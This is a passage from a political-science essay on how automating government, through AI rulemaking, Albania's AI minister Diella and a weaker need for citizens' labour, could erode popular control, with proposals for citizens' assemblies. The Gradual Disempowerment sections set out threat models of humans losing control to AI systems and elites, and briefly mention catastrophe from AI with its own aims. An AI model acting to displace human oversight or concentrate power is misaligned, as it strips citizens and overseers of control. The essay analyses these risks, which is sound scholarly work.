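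Reviewers may also overrule a system because they disagree with the values it reflects. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges in Virginia who received a score predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Young people get high scores because they reoffend more often, but judges often treated youth as a reason for mercy. The judges may have understood the risk correctly, since how much mercy young people deserve is a moral question that a forecast can't answer.

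Studies published in 2025 suggest that people do not reliably catch bad advice from AI. In an experiment by the European Commission's research centre, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice. In a trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI diagnosed written cases with the help of a ChatGPT model. Doctors whose advice contained planted errors in half the cases scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for those whose advice had no planted errors.

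The trial was small, and the model is now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but a reviewer who rarely sees a mistake may stop looking for them. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, members of the public hardly noticed newer models' false claims, but few experiments have tested officials who review the newest models' work.

Human sign-off seems most likely to matter when reviewers have information or values that the system lacks, enough time to use them, and no reason to fear disagreeing. Ascher adds that checking the work must be easier than redoing it. A lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court judgment, but would struggle to check a model's claim that the rule fits every judgment.

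In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and her colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better. As models improve, overruling them will more often make decisions less accurate, and agencies will have a good argument for no longer letting people do it. But people also need a way to change a system's target, and accuracy only measures how well the system meets it.

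### Language models in American rulemaking

An American agency that wants to make or repeal a rule must normally publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to the important ones and explain its final decision. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to have Google's Gemini write the drafts. "We want good enough," the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues, according to meeting notes. He said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to write a draft.

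At a demonstration the month before, a presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations. One employee took this to mean that staff would "proofread this machine product". The document Gemini produced there apparently lacked the text of the regulation. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished. Two senior officials elsewhere in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading the way, and one called the claim marketing.

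Other agencies use models mainly to read public comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses one to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a proposal, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Former officials warn in the same piece that courts may overturn rules made with AI. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts the documents. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes AI in rulemaking, describes a planned tool called SweetREX that would handle every step from choosing a rule to repeal to drafting the final text, with human approval only if the agency wanted it.

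These tools could make the procedure look better than before. An essay on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, describes a hypothetical housing agency that uses AI to draft a repeal, analyse all the comments and answer them, with a human checking each draft. The public might get more individual replies than usual. But the duty to respond was useful partly because officials had to think about an objection to write a good answer. Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, quotes Tara Aida, who thinks the law may now err by treating writing "as a proxy for intellectual engagement".

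Ascher suggests testing this by running a model on comments from past rules and comparing its summary with the agency's own. The British government tried something similar in 2025, using a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. It reported that the tool had identified nearly the same themes as human analysts. That is reassuring about the summaries, but it doesn't show whether an official who reads only the summary will ever change a rule because of it.

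Staff cuts may determine how much human review takes place. The Transportation Department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. In October an IT official at the Agriculture Department, Rudolf Rojas, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wanted instead to give AI agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An adviser at the customs agency disagreed and wanted humans to stay involved.

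Elected politicians may gain control here rather than lose it. An administration that wants to repeal many rules used to depend on experienced civil servants to write the documents, and they could work slowly or raise objections. With drafts available in minutes, appointees may get more of what they want. The experts could lose control, and so could members of the public who can't read hundreds of proposals before the deadlines.

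### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister and promised that it would free public tenders from corruption. Diella may play little part in deciding who wins a contract, although its appointment looks like the most complete delegation so far.

Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers challenged the presidential decrees behind Diella's appointment. The Constitutional Court rejected the challenge on 8 October 2026 and said that AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). The full reasoning followed in November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's view that Diella is a program without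 legal capacity, so the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to it. Legally, therefore, the minister is a data-processing tool, and the decrees concern only the prime minister. Two judges dissented and wanted to strike down the provisions.

People will also make the decisions under the government's procurement plans, with technology supporting every stage, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. When Rama presented a new central purchasing system, he said that work on its electronic platform was only about to start and that Diella was preparing to offer algorithms for each step, such as writing specifications and evaluating bids. The economy minister's target for first using AI in procurement was the following autumn, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

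Diella introduced the reform in a video message at the launch, 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports, much as a British monarch reads out a programme that ministers have written. In Bagehot's terms, the machine is the dignified part, which is meant to win trust, and officials are the efficient part. Those officials include staff at the state IT agency, which built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that investigators are looking into whether the agency rigged tenders.

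Rama could answer that procurement has improved. By his figures, the share of procedures that the government negotiated directly, without competition, fell from 31 per cent in 2012 to 2.4 per cent last year. If he is right, ordinary reforms deserve the credit, since most of the fall came before Diella became a minister. Diella's role is ceremonial now, but it will gain real influence if the new platform lets Diella's algorithms decide which bids qualify. The court's ruling will then mean only that someone else has to answer for those decisions.

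### Three predictions

Bagehot's theory suggests that ministers' approval of automated decisions will become ceremonial. A low rate of overruling would be weak evidence of this. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 300 of them wrong, and two offices each overrule 100. One corrects 90 mistakes, while the other corrects 10 and spoils 90 good decisions. Both overrule 1% of decisions, but only the first is a useful check. An agency could tell them apart by adding invented claims with known errors and counting how many its staff catch, as airports do with false images of weapons in baggage scans. The best time to test ministers' approval is after an election. If a new minister with opposite views approves the system's recommendations unchanged, the approval was probably a formality.

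Mair's account of responsible government suggests that a model's forecast will become one more constraint that ministers have no answer to. Human forecasters already have this effect. In March 2025 Britain's fiscal watchdog estimated that planned benefit cuts would save £3.4 billion instead of about £5 billion, and the chancellor quickly added further cuts to meet her own budget rule. The constraint was not absolute, since Labour MPs forced the government to drop much of the package that summer. MPs could dispute the forecast because it rested on written assumptions. A learned model might be more accurate but offer nothing comparable to dispute. But if the model were cheap to run, the opposition could produce its own forecast. This prediction would gain support if parties began to abandon popular promises because of the output of a model that nobody outside government could rerun. It would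 lose support if ministers often went ahead despite a bad forecast and stayed in office.

If depoliticization theory is right, blame for bad decisions will move from ministers to the automated system. In August 2020 England's exam regulator used an algorithm to replace exams that the pandemic had cancelled, and it lowered nearly 40 per cent of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. Students protested, and ministers dropped the results after four days. Boris Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm", although it had kept grades from rising, as its designers intended. The head of the regulator resigned and the education department's top civil servant lost his job, but the education secretary stayed for another year. Voters noticed the lowered grades because everybody got their results on the same morning. People whose benefit claims fail one at a time may never learn that others have the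 same problem, so the clearest sign of successful blame-shifting would be a long series of wrong decisions for which no minister ever had to answer.

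## What happens when a state needs its citizens less

A government that automated all its offices would still depend on the people outside it to pay taxes on their wages and serve in its army. Several theories hold that rulers gave their subjects a say because of this dependence. If so, automation could weaken popular control by reducing that dependence, even where officials carefully check every decision.

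### Why rulers gave up control

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that war built European states. Rulers needed money and recruits for their armies, and people provided them more readily if they got something in return. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he traced representative assemblies, and much later some welfare spending, to this bargaining, although rulers rarely intended either.

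Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, concluded that taxpayers with movable property would gain most from such bargains, because they could put it out of the tax collector's reach.

For example, a king taxes wool merchants and landowners at 40 per cent, and each group has property worth 100. He wants a war that both groups oppose. If he fights, the merchants ship half their wool abroad, so he can tax only 50. If he makes peace, they ship a tenth, and he can tax 90. The landowners can't move their land, so he can tax all 100 of their property in either case.

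| | Tax if the king fights | Tax if he makes peace | Gain from giving way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 20 | 36 | 16 |
| Landowners | 40 | 40 | 0 |

If the war is worth 10 to the king, he will give it up to keep the merchants' taxes. He would give up nothing for the landowners, who dislike the war just as much and pay more, because they cannot leave. The structural power of business rests on the same calculation, which favours those who can leave, and they may be a small minority.

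The history fits this logic only in part. The Hundred Years' War led the kings of England and France to make similar demands on their subjects. But the historian Gerald Harriss writes that taxation gave parliament a central role in England, while in France it eventually strengthened absolute monarchy. The political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis, in a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, thinks the usual account of England is backwards, and that constitutional government grew there because the state was strong enough to make its richest subjects pay. So a ruler's need for money doesn't produce representation by itself. Whether taxpayers can act together probably matters too.

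Most people had neither wool nor land to tax. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explained in 2000 why elites gave them the vote anyway. The threat of revolution is usually brief, and an elite can calm it by promising to share its wealth. But the poor know the elite can break this promise once the threat has passed. Giving them the vote makes the promise more credible because they still have the vote afterward.

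*Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a paper on why capitalism survives its crises, cites evidence from Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen that, between 1820 and 1938, European countries extended the vote when the threat of revolution was higher. It also mentions that Bismarck gave German workers social insurance in the 1880s while banning their party. A government that fears revolt may therefore give people benefits without giving them any control.

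Military service gave ordinary people another kind of leverage. When Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, campaigners demanded "one man, one gun, one vote", and within a decade parliament had extended the vote to most men.

### What oil states show

Oil offers a rough test of these theories, because a government can sell it without much help from most of its citizens. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each from 0 to 10 for democracy and tested whether fuel exports, as a share of the economy, predicted the score five years later. He controlled for income, religion, OECD membership and how democratic each country was at the start.

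He estimated that a country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points. Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This difference is what one would expect if governments listen to people whose work they need, because farming employs far more people for the same export income.

Ross tested several explanations for the link between oil and weaker democracy. Governments with oil money may tax lightly, so people have less reason to demand a say, and may spend generously to keep people content. These governments may also buy more soldiers and police. Ross found that countries were more democratic where more of the revenue came from personal and business taxes. But accounting for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 per cent, and the link between taxes and democracy faded within two or three years. Oil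 exporters did spend more on their armed forces.

Ross reports in a footnote that when he compared each country only with itself over time, he could no longer distinguish the effect of oil from chance. This suggests the main objection to his argument, which is that oil states may have been undemocratic for older reasons and might have been undemocratic even without oil.

In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tested whether resource income harms democracy, using data on 168 countries that in some cases went back to 1800. They tracked each country as its resource income rose and compared it with neighbours that had few resources. They found no general harm, and in some tests a slight benefit.

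Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that two centuries was too long to treat as a single period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then governments nationalised their oil industries and the money went to rulers. Andersen and Ross found that oil had hindered democracy after that change but not before. This is plausible because the theory is about states with their own income, but it leaves a much shorter period to study.

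Kevin Tsui looked for a better comparison in oil discoveries, which depend partly on luck. He estimated in 2011 that finding 100 billion barrels left a country almost 20 percentage points less democratic after three decades than its earlier trend implied. In 2014 David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Roberts Clark found that oil helped dictatorships survive but did not make existing democracies more likely to collapse. Thad Dunning's *Crude Democracy* (2008) argues that resource wealth can promote either dictatorship or democracy. When oil pays for public services, the rich have less reason to fear that the majority will tax them, so they may be more willing to tolerate democracy.

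Norway is the usual example of a democracy that oil did not harm. It had parliamentary government from 1884 and universal suffrage from 1913, and drillers found its first big oil field only in 1969. The state puts its oil income into a fund, now worth about $2 trillion, and tries to spend no more than about 3 per cent of the fund a year.

Ross's model suggests that wealth helped, not just timing. In a country of 20 million people, a discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the country's democracy score by 0.93 points if income were $800 a head, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

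However, the Norwegian state has always needed its citizens' work and taxes. In 1995 Norway's fuel exports equalled 13 per cent of its economy, compared with 46 per cent in Kuwait. Most adults had jobs outside the oil industry and paid high taxes. Norway is therefore good evidence that an established democracy can cope with a large unearned income, but weak evidence about a state that could also do without its citizens' work.

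### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from oil to nearly everything people do for a state. They think economies, cultures and governments have served people fairly well because none of them could run without people. AI could replace the workers who pay taxes and can strike, the officials who can refuse an order or leak it, and the soldiers who can decline to shoot. Firms and agencies would replace people because machines were cheaper or better, and those that held back would lose to their rivals, so this could happen without any machine rebelling.

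The effects could reinforce one another. People who lose their wages have less to spend, so firms have less reason to make what those people want. Companies that own AI could use their profits to lobby against limits on it. If machines also produced most news and entertainment, people might come to see the change as good, or at least inevitable, and would be less likely to ask the government for protection.

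*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a narrower version, the "intelligence curse", in which every industry could come to resemble oil extraction because owners could rent AI workers instead of hiring people. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a large population used to make a country powerful against its rivals, but that the number of advanced AI chips it has may come to matter more. A government would then have less of a selfish reason to keep its people healthy and educated.

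Control by force also needs people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants near the end, together about one for every 60 inhabitants (Page, 2026, *AI and democracy*). AI could watch everybody at a fraction of the cost. But surveillance did not save the East German regime. When about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the security forces let them pass. Such a government would probably benefit more from machines that carried out its orders than from better surveillance.

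### Criticism and replies

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, agrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that states may lose interest in citizens whose work has no economic value. But he doubts that everybody would lose control. Income from the machines would go to their owners, and the leaders of governments and AI companies could ask honest AI advisers whether they were about to lose power. He therefore expects a few people to hold most of the power. He estimates that a future in which all humans lose control, even though AI does what it is told, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with aims of its own.

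This matters a great deal for humanity's survival, but less for democracy. Davidson thinks a small elite would keep its power but accepts that most other people might lose theirs. If elections still continued, the result would closely resemble post-democracy.

Jan Kulveit replied that property is a weaker protection than it looks, because it is only as secure as the state that enforces it. He pointed out that Britain collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has little say in how ministers spend them. Another defender of the paper added that a worker who loses his savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

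A critic objected to the royal comparison because English kings did not lose power quietly. That is true of the seventeenth century, when Parliament's side executed Charles I and later drove out James II. Later monarchs lost the veto and the choice of prime minister peacefully, but they all knew what had happened to Charles and James.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios feedback always makes things worse and people barely resist. He expects people to organise, possibly well before AI can replace them, and thinks the fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval by itself. That seems likely, given how quickly AI has become a political issue. But people can resist most effectively while employers and governments still need them, so a movement that formed early would have a much better chance of succeeding than one that formed after the jobs had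 gone.

### How far this has gone

American employees now receive about half of gross domestic income in pay and benefits, down from about 58 per cent in 1970. Most of the fall came before language models could do much useful work, and economists also blame trade, weaker unions and the growth of very large firms. Pay can rise even when workers' share of income falls. If national income grows from 100 to 110 while their share falls from 52 to 50 per cent, their pay rises from 52 to 55.

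Tax revenue is a more direct measure of how much the state needs workers. American statistics do not separate taxes on labour from taxes on capital, so labour's share can only be roughly estimated. In the 2024 fiscal year, payroll taxes provided about 35 per cent of federal revenue and individual income tax about 49 per cent. Wages make up around two thirds of declared income, so taxes on labour provided roughly two thirds of federal revenue. Corporate income tax provided about 11 per cent. In the European Union, taxes on labour provide about half of all tax revenue.

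The United States is far from being able to do without its workers' taxes. In Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya, by contrast, oil has at times supplied more than half of government revenue.

If wages did shrink, governments would need another source of money. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

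(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε reflects how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 40 per cent of GDP when labour earns half of all income, but just under 10 per cent when it earns a tenth.

Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on AI use, which they call a token tax after the units in which AI companies bill for text. At a rate of 10 per cent, a customer who spent $100 on AI would pay another $10 in tax. The money would go to the country where the customer lives, even if the model ran abroad. Business use would be exempt, so only final consumers would pay the tax. Irwin and colleagues want governments to adopt it soon, while governments still have a reason to care about citizens.

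The tax could keep hospitals open, but people could still lose influence. Saudi Arabia and Oman have given citizens jobs and free services for decades, yet neither lets them vote the government out. Irwin and colleagues wrongly write that most people in the two countries live in abject poverty, when their actual situation is arguably a better warning. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to recognise that a tax is not enough, since they want to tax AI services and also give people some of the leverage that their labour provides now. For that to work, people would have to control something valuable that they could withhold.

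### What parties, taxes and strikes would show

Katz and Mair's cartel theory suggests that an early sign would appear inside political parties. Parties have already replaced much of their members' money with state subsidies, and AI could replace much of the members' work, such as writing leaflets and calling voters. Leaders could then ignore the members without losing much. The theory would gain support if parties with few volunteers started doing as well as parties with many, and if leaders stopped giving members a say over candidates and policy.

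But cheap campaigning also helps outsiders. In Japan, the engineer Takahiro Anno founded a party called Team Mirai in May 2025, used AI tools to gather policy suggestions from the public, and won a seat in the upper house two months later. If many others did the same, the old parties would find it harder to restrict competition.

A second sign would be a state's dependence on a few taxpayers. In the earlier example, workers replaced by machines would be worse off than the landowners, because they would have no taxes to pay the king, whatever he did. An AI company that could move its profits abroad would be in the merchants' position. Structural power theory therefore predicts that governments will become more careful with such companies as their share of revenue grows.

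Ireland already has some experience of relying less on its citizens for revenue. Corporation tax provides more than a quarter of its tax revenue, and three companies pay an estimated 40 per cent or more of that. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect about €13 billion in back taxes from Apple. The Irish government went to court to avoid receiving the money, and lost in 2024. Few governments would fight for eight years against collecting tax, but Ireland had legal arguments and wanted to reassure other investors too, so it was not simply obeying Apple.

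Strikes would show whether workers still have leverage. In 1981, American air traffic controllers went on strike, and President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors and military controllers kept most flights going. In October 2024, dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a pay rise of about 62 per cent over six years. Their union later secured limits on automation. If AI weakens labour, more strikes should fail as the controllers' strike did, starting in the jobs that machines do best.

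The number of people a state needs may matter less than who they are. Iran's government depended on oil revenue, but in late 1978 the oil workers went on strike and production fell by more than half. The shah left the country the following January. A heavily automated state might depend in the same way on a few thousand electricians and data-centre technicians, who would have enormous leverage and might use it only for their own benefit.

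Governments that can ignore strikes may also misjudge how angry people are. Research on the backlash against globalisation found that displaced workers often turned to the radical right, and that those in hardship tended to withdraw from politics. Fewer strikes and protests could therefore mean that people are content or that they have given up. Surveys of whether people think they have a say would help distinguish the two.

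### Whether votes still bind

Voters have a legal right to dismiss a government whether or not it needs them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporate status for AI agents, relies on this right when it discusses disempowerment, arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. A critic in the online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that people were starving while the country built things for machines.

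Pensioners are good evidence for this reply. They no longer work or fight, and many receive more from the state than they pay in, but politicians are afraid to cut their pensions because they vote. Their position differs somewhat from that of a permanently unemployed population, because they have paid in for decades and often have working children who support their claims.

Alaska has had no state income tax since 1980 and pays every resident a share of its oil wealth each year. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Two years later Mike Dunleavy won the governorship by promising far larger payments, although legislators have usually approved less than he wanted. Alaskans' votes clearly affect a government that hardly taxes them. But federal courts protect their right to vote, and the federal government taxes their wages.

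A right to vote can disappear when nobody enforces the law. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896. Two years later a new state constitution introduced literacy and property tests, and by 1904 only about 1,300 were left. The US constitution had prohibited racial discrimination in voting since 1870, but in 1903 the Supreme Court refused to help Black citizens whom Alabama would not register. The disenfranchisement of Black southerners also counts against the bargaining theories, because southern landowners badly needed Black workers and took away their votes anyway.

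The legal reply is therefore right that votes can work even when the state doesn't need its citizens economically, but only if someone makes the government obey the result. Today that takes many people, including election officials, judges and police officers, and a leader who wanted to ignore a defeat would have to win over many of them. If automated systems did most of their work, far fewer people could refuse to cooperate. A defeated government would then leave office only if those few insisted on it, or if the systems rejected unlawful orders.

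## Decline or change of form, and proposals to restore popular control

The exclusion of Black southerners is also a problem for post-democracy theory, because Crouch placed America's democratic moment in the 1930s, when few of them could vote. As late as 1964, fewer than 7 per cent of Black adults in Mississippi were registered. Western Europe had similar exclusions during its own democratic moment. Swiss men voted two to one against women's suffrage in national elections in 1959 and approved it only in 1971. Any decline in democracy since the middle of the twentieth century therefore began from a period when many people could not vote.

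### The golden-age objection

Those who could take part may not have had much say either, if Andeweg is right that mass parties directed their members from above. He points out that Mair's later work used the mass party as the standard for all parties, which Katz and Mair had warned against in 1995. Nobody has tested the assumption that democracy needs such parties. When countries gave everyone the vote, many people doubted that representation could work on that scale. Few foresaw that mass parties would make it work, and something equally unexpected might replace them.

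Complaints about hollow democracy are also centuries old. Pabst, in *On the Retreat and Self-Erosion of Democracy*, quotes Alexis de Tocqueville's warning, from 1840, that a gentle servitude might coexist with "some of the outward forms of freedom". The French historian Pierre Rosanvallon, in *Counter-Democracy* (2008), finds distrust of representatives in a manifesto that English radicals published in 1649, and thinks much of today's gloom rests on nostalgia for an idealised past. Alonso, Keane and Merkel, in *Rethinking the future of representative democracy*, observe that elections would lose their purpose if representatives never disappointed anyone, so some disappointment may be necessary.

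### Did voters ever control policy?

In *Democracy for realists*, the American political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels (2016) doubt that voters ever had the control that theories of decline say they lost. They call the usual view of democracy, that people know what they want and choose the party that will do it, a "folk theory". Most people pay little attention to politics, acquire their party loyalties in childhood and take many opinions from their party. For example, the American budget deficit fell by more than half in Bill Clinton's first term, yet most Republicans in a 1996 survey thought it had grown. Moderately well-informed Republicans were wrong more often than the least informed.

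A less demanding theory requires voters only to judge results. Achen and Bartels think voters do this badly too, because they blame governments for things no government controls. They estimate that Al Gore lost seven states in the 2000 presidential election because voters were angry about droughts and floods. Voters also judge governments mostly on income growth in the last months before an election. Suppose incomes grow by 3 per cent a year for three years under one government and not at all in the fourth, while under another they don't grow for three years and then grow by 3 per cent in the fourth. People end up about 9 per cent richer under the first government and only 3 per cent richer under the second, but the second is more likely to win re-election.

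Some of this evidence is disputed. Achen and Bartels also argued that shark attacks in New Jersey cost President Woodrow Wilson votes in 1916, but in 2018 Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall examined many more shark attacks and found no systematic effect on elections. The political psychologist Leonie Huddy replied in *The Group Foundations of Democratic Political Behavior* that group loyalties are not empty, because groups become political when their members share a grievance that politics could remedy.

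The evidence that extending the vote changed health spending is hard to reconcile with the claim that voters never had any control to lose. Achen and Bartels's own theory also allows for a decline. They think voting gives people limited power, and that ordinary people's interests count mainly when unions, civic associations and similar groups fight for them. About a third of American workers belonged to a union in the mid-1950s, compared with about a tenth now. On this theory, ordinary Americans have probably lost influence even if they never chose policies at the ballot box.

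### How a decline can be real without a golden age

Defenders of post-democracy theory can answer that how many people may vote is separate from how much their votes control. Suppose that in 1960 a country let 80 of its 100 adults vote, and policy followed voters' wishes on 50 of 100 disputed questions. Today all 100 can vote, but policy follows their wishes on only 30. The 20 formerly excluded adults have gained influence, while the other 80 have lost some. Defenders can therefore argue that the country has become less responsive, while accepting that it is more inclusive and without idealizing 1960.

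This answer is good in principle, but it needs figures for both dates, and studies of responsiveness rarely go back that far. Surveys of trust go back further, though they don't measure responsiveness. *A Crisis of Political Trust?* (Valgarðsson, Jennings and colleagues, 2025) combined 3,377 surveys from 143 countries between 1958 and 2019. Trust in representative institutions had generally fallen in recent decades, while trust in the institutions that carry out policy had stayed level or risen. People therefore seem dissatisfied with representation in particular rather than with authority in general.

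### Critical citizens and audience democracy

Pippa Norris interprets such surveys more optimistically. In *Democratic Deficit* (2011) she found no consistent fall in support for the political system in established democracies, but she did find a gap between what people want from democracy and how they think it performs. She had earlier used the term "critical citizens" for people who hold democratic ideals but are dissatisfied with the results. In *Is a Crisis of Trust Necessarily a Bad Thing?*, Stoker, Jennings and Norris question whether falling trust is always harmful. It may not be, since some governments don't deserve trust. But ministers can tolerate distrust, so critical citizens still need an election, a protest or a court case to change a decision.

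The French political theorist Bernard Manin argued in *The principles of representative government* (1997) that one form of representation was replacing another. He noted that James Madison and other founders of representative government considered it different from democracy, and better. He also distinguished between acting through a messenger, who delivers exactly what the sender wrote, and acting through a banker, who decides where to invest a customer's savings and leaves the customer control over only the return. Manin's history suggests that representatives have always been closer to bankers.

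Manin used the term "audience democracy" for the form of representative government that followed the weakening of class and religious loyalties. Leaders use the media to propose the issues that divide the electorate, and voters react. This audience has more power than the one Runciman describes because it can vote the leaders out. In *Is representative democracy really democratic?* (2008), an interview by the political theorist Hélène Landemore, Manin stressed that regular elections give politicians a reason to anticipate the voters' verdict. Voters can therefore influence decisions before politicians make them.

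Voters have less power over which questions come up. Manin thought politicians would discover voters' concerns by trial and error, since a politician who picks the wrong issue loses. That should work unless all the main parties have a reason to avoid the issue. He also believed that non-partisan media gave people of all parties roughly the same facts, as in the Watergate scandal. That description of the media fitted the 1990s better than the present.

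### Counter-democracy and monitory democracy

Rosanvallon looks at what citizens do between elections. He uses "counter-democracy" for three powers that support electoral democracy: overseeing those in office, preventing decisions and passing judgment on them. Prevention can change policy, as it did in December 2018, when the French government dropped a planned rise in fuel tax after weeks of protests by the "yellow vests".

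It is harder to use these powers to get something done. In a chapter called *The sense of powerlessness and symbols of depoliticization*, Rosanvallon admits that "the citizen-as-watchdog gains what the citizen-as-voter loses", because elected officials under constant pressure have less room to act. In the earlier water example, protesters might have stopped a price rise but could not have negotiated a better contract.

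The Australian political theorist John Keane is more optimistic. In a book extract published in ThePrint, he describes a "monitory democracy" in which many new bodies scrutinise power. His examples include election monitors, truth commissions and South Korea's "bridge doctors", engineering students who volunteer to check the safety of bridges. His *A Short History of the Future of Elections* adds campaign groups such as Greenpeace, and argues that the growth of such bodies is causing elections and parties to lose influence over citizens' lives.

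Keane says such bodies force governments to change their agendas, but their powers vary widely. Participatory budgeting, which began in Brazil, lets residents decide how to spend part of a city's money. Sónia Gonçalves found in 2014 that Brazilian municipalities that adopted it spent more on health and sanitation and had lower infant mortality. Most of Keane's other examples can only investigate and publish. Wales's future generations commissioner can make recommendations but can't overrule anyone. In 2019 the first minister cancelled a motorway that the commissioner had opposed, but he cited its cost as well as the environment, so it is hard to say how much her opposition mattered. Most of these watchdogs are also unelected, and people with time and money find it easier to start one.

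### Rebuilding parties

If voters have lost control because parties stopped representing them, an obvious remedy is to give ordinary people more power inside parties. Britain's Labour Party tried this in 2015, when it let anyone who paid £3 vote for its leader. Members and supporters chose Jeremy Corbyn, a left-winger whom few Labour MPs wanted. In 2016 his MPs voted no confidence in him by 172 to 40, but members re-elected him. Labour's membership fell from about 564,000 at the end of 2017 to about 333,000 at the end of 2024.

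The episode shows that people will still join a party when they think it matters. But Labour's heavy defeat in 2019 also shows that control by members differs from control by voters. In *Responsible Parties* (2018), Frances Rosenbluth and Ian Shapiro argue that voters are better served by strong parties whose MPs choose the leader, because MPs need to win over the wider electorate. Achen and Bartels similarly think reformers were wrong to weaken politicians' role in choosing candidates. However, stronger leaders would help voters only if the parties competed. If the parties formed a cartel, stronger leaders would make it easier for them to keep their bargain with each other.

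### Citizens' assemblies in Ireland, France and Belgium

Landemore's *Open Democracy* (2020) proposes giving a central role in lawmaking to assemblies of ordinary people chosen by lot. Athens filled most public offices this way, but Manin found that no representative government of the last two centuries had used lot to assign any political power. A lottery gives everyone the same chance of being chosen, whereas Manin argued that elections necessarily favour people who stand out in some way that voters admire.

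In practice, random selection gives everyone the same chance of an invitation, and most people decline. Suppose half the public trusts politicians and half does not, and 6 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second accept. Three quarters of the volunteers will trust politicians. Organisers can use official figures to correct for age or education, but they can correct for trust only if they ask about it.

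Ireland has the best-known success. From November 2016 to April 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge spent five weekends discussing the country's near-total ban on abortion. An Irish Times poll in October 2016 had found that most people wanted limited exceptions, and only about a fifth wanted access as broad as Britain's. But 64 per cent of the assembly's members recommended allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee then recommended a limit of 12 weeks. In May 2018, 66 per cent of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban, and parliament changed the law that December.

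French politicians kept more power over the result. After the yellow vest protests, President Macron convened 150 citizens to propose ways to cut carbon emissions and promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". The citizens made 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three almost immediately, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends, and the government weakened others. For example, the citizens wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected only a few routes. The members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had followed their proposals. In 2024, Alina Averchenkova and her colleagues at the London School of Economics gave a somewhat more favourable assessment, finding that the state had carried out about a fifth of the proposals in full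 and about half in part or by other means.

Belgium's small German-speaking community has made citizens' assemblies permanent. Since 2019, a council of 24 citizens has chosen subjects for assemblies selected by lot, such as care, inclusive schooling and affordable housing. Parliament has to debate each assembly's recommendations with the assembly's members and explain any refusal. Parliament still decides, and some matters belong to Belgium's federal government. But the council gives citizens a regular way to raise subjects that the parties would prefer to avoid, whereas politicians set the subjects for the Irish and French assemblies.

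### Do advisory assemblies add control or ceremony?

In 2020 the OECD had data on the outcomes of 55 deliberative processes. In about three quarters of them, authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations, but they may mostly have accepted proposals they already liked. Joan Font and his colleagues followed 571 proposals from participatory processes in Spanish municipalities and found in 2018 that authorities were much less likely to adopt a proposal if it was expensive or challenged existing policy. A council could therefore accept most proposals while conceding very little.

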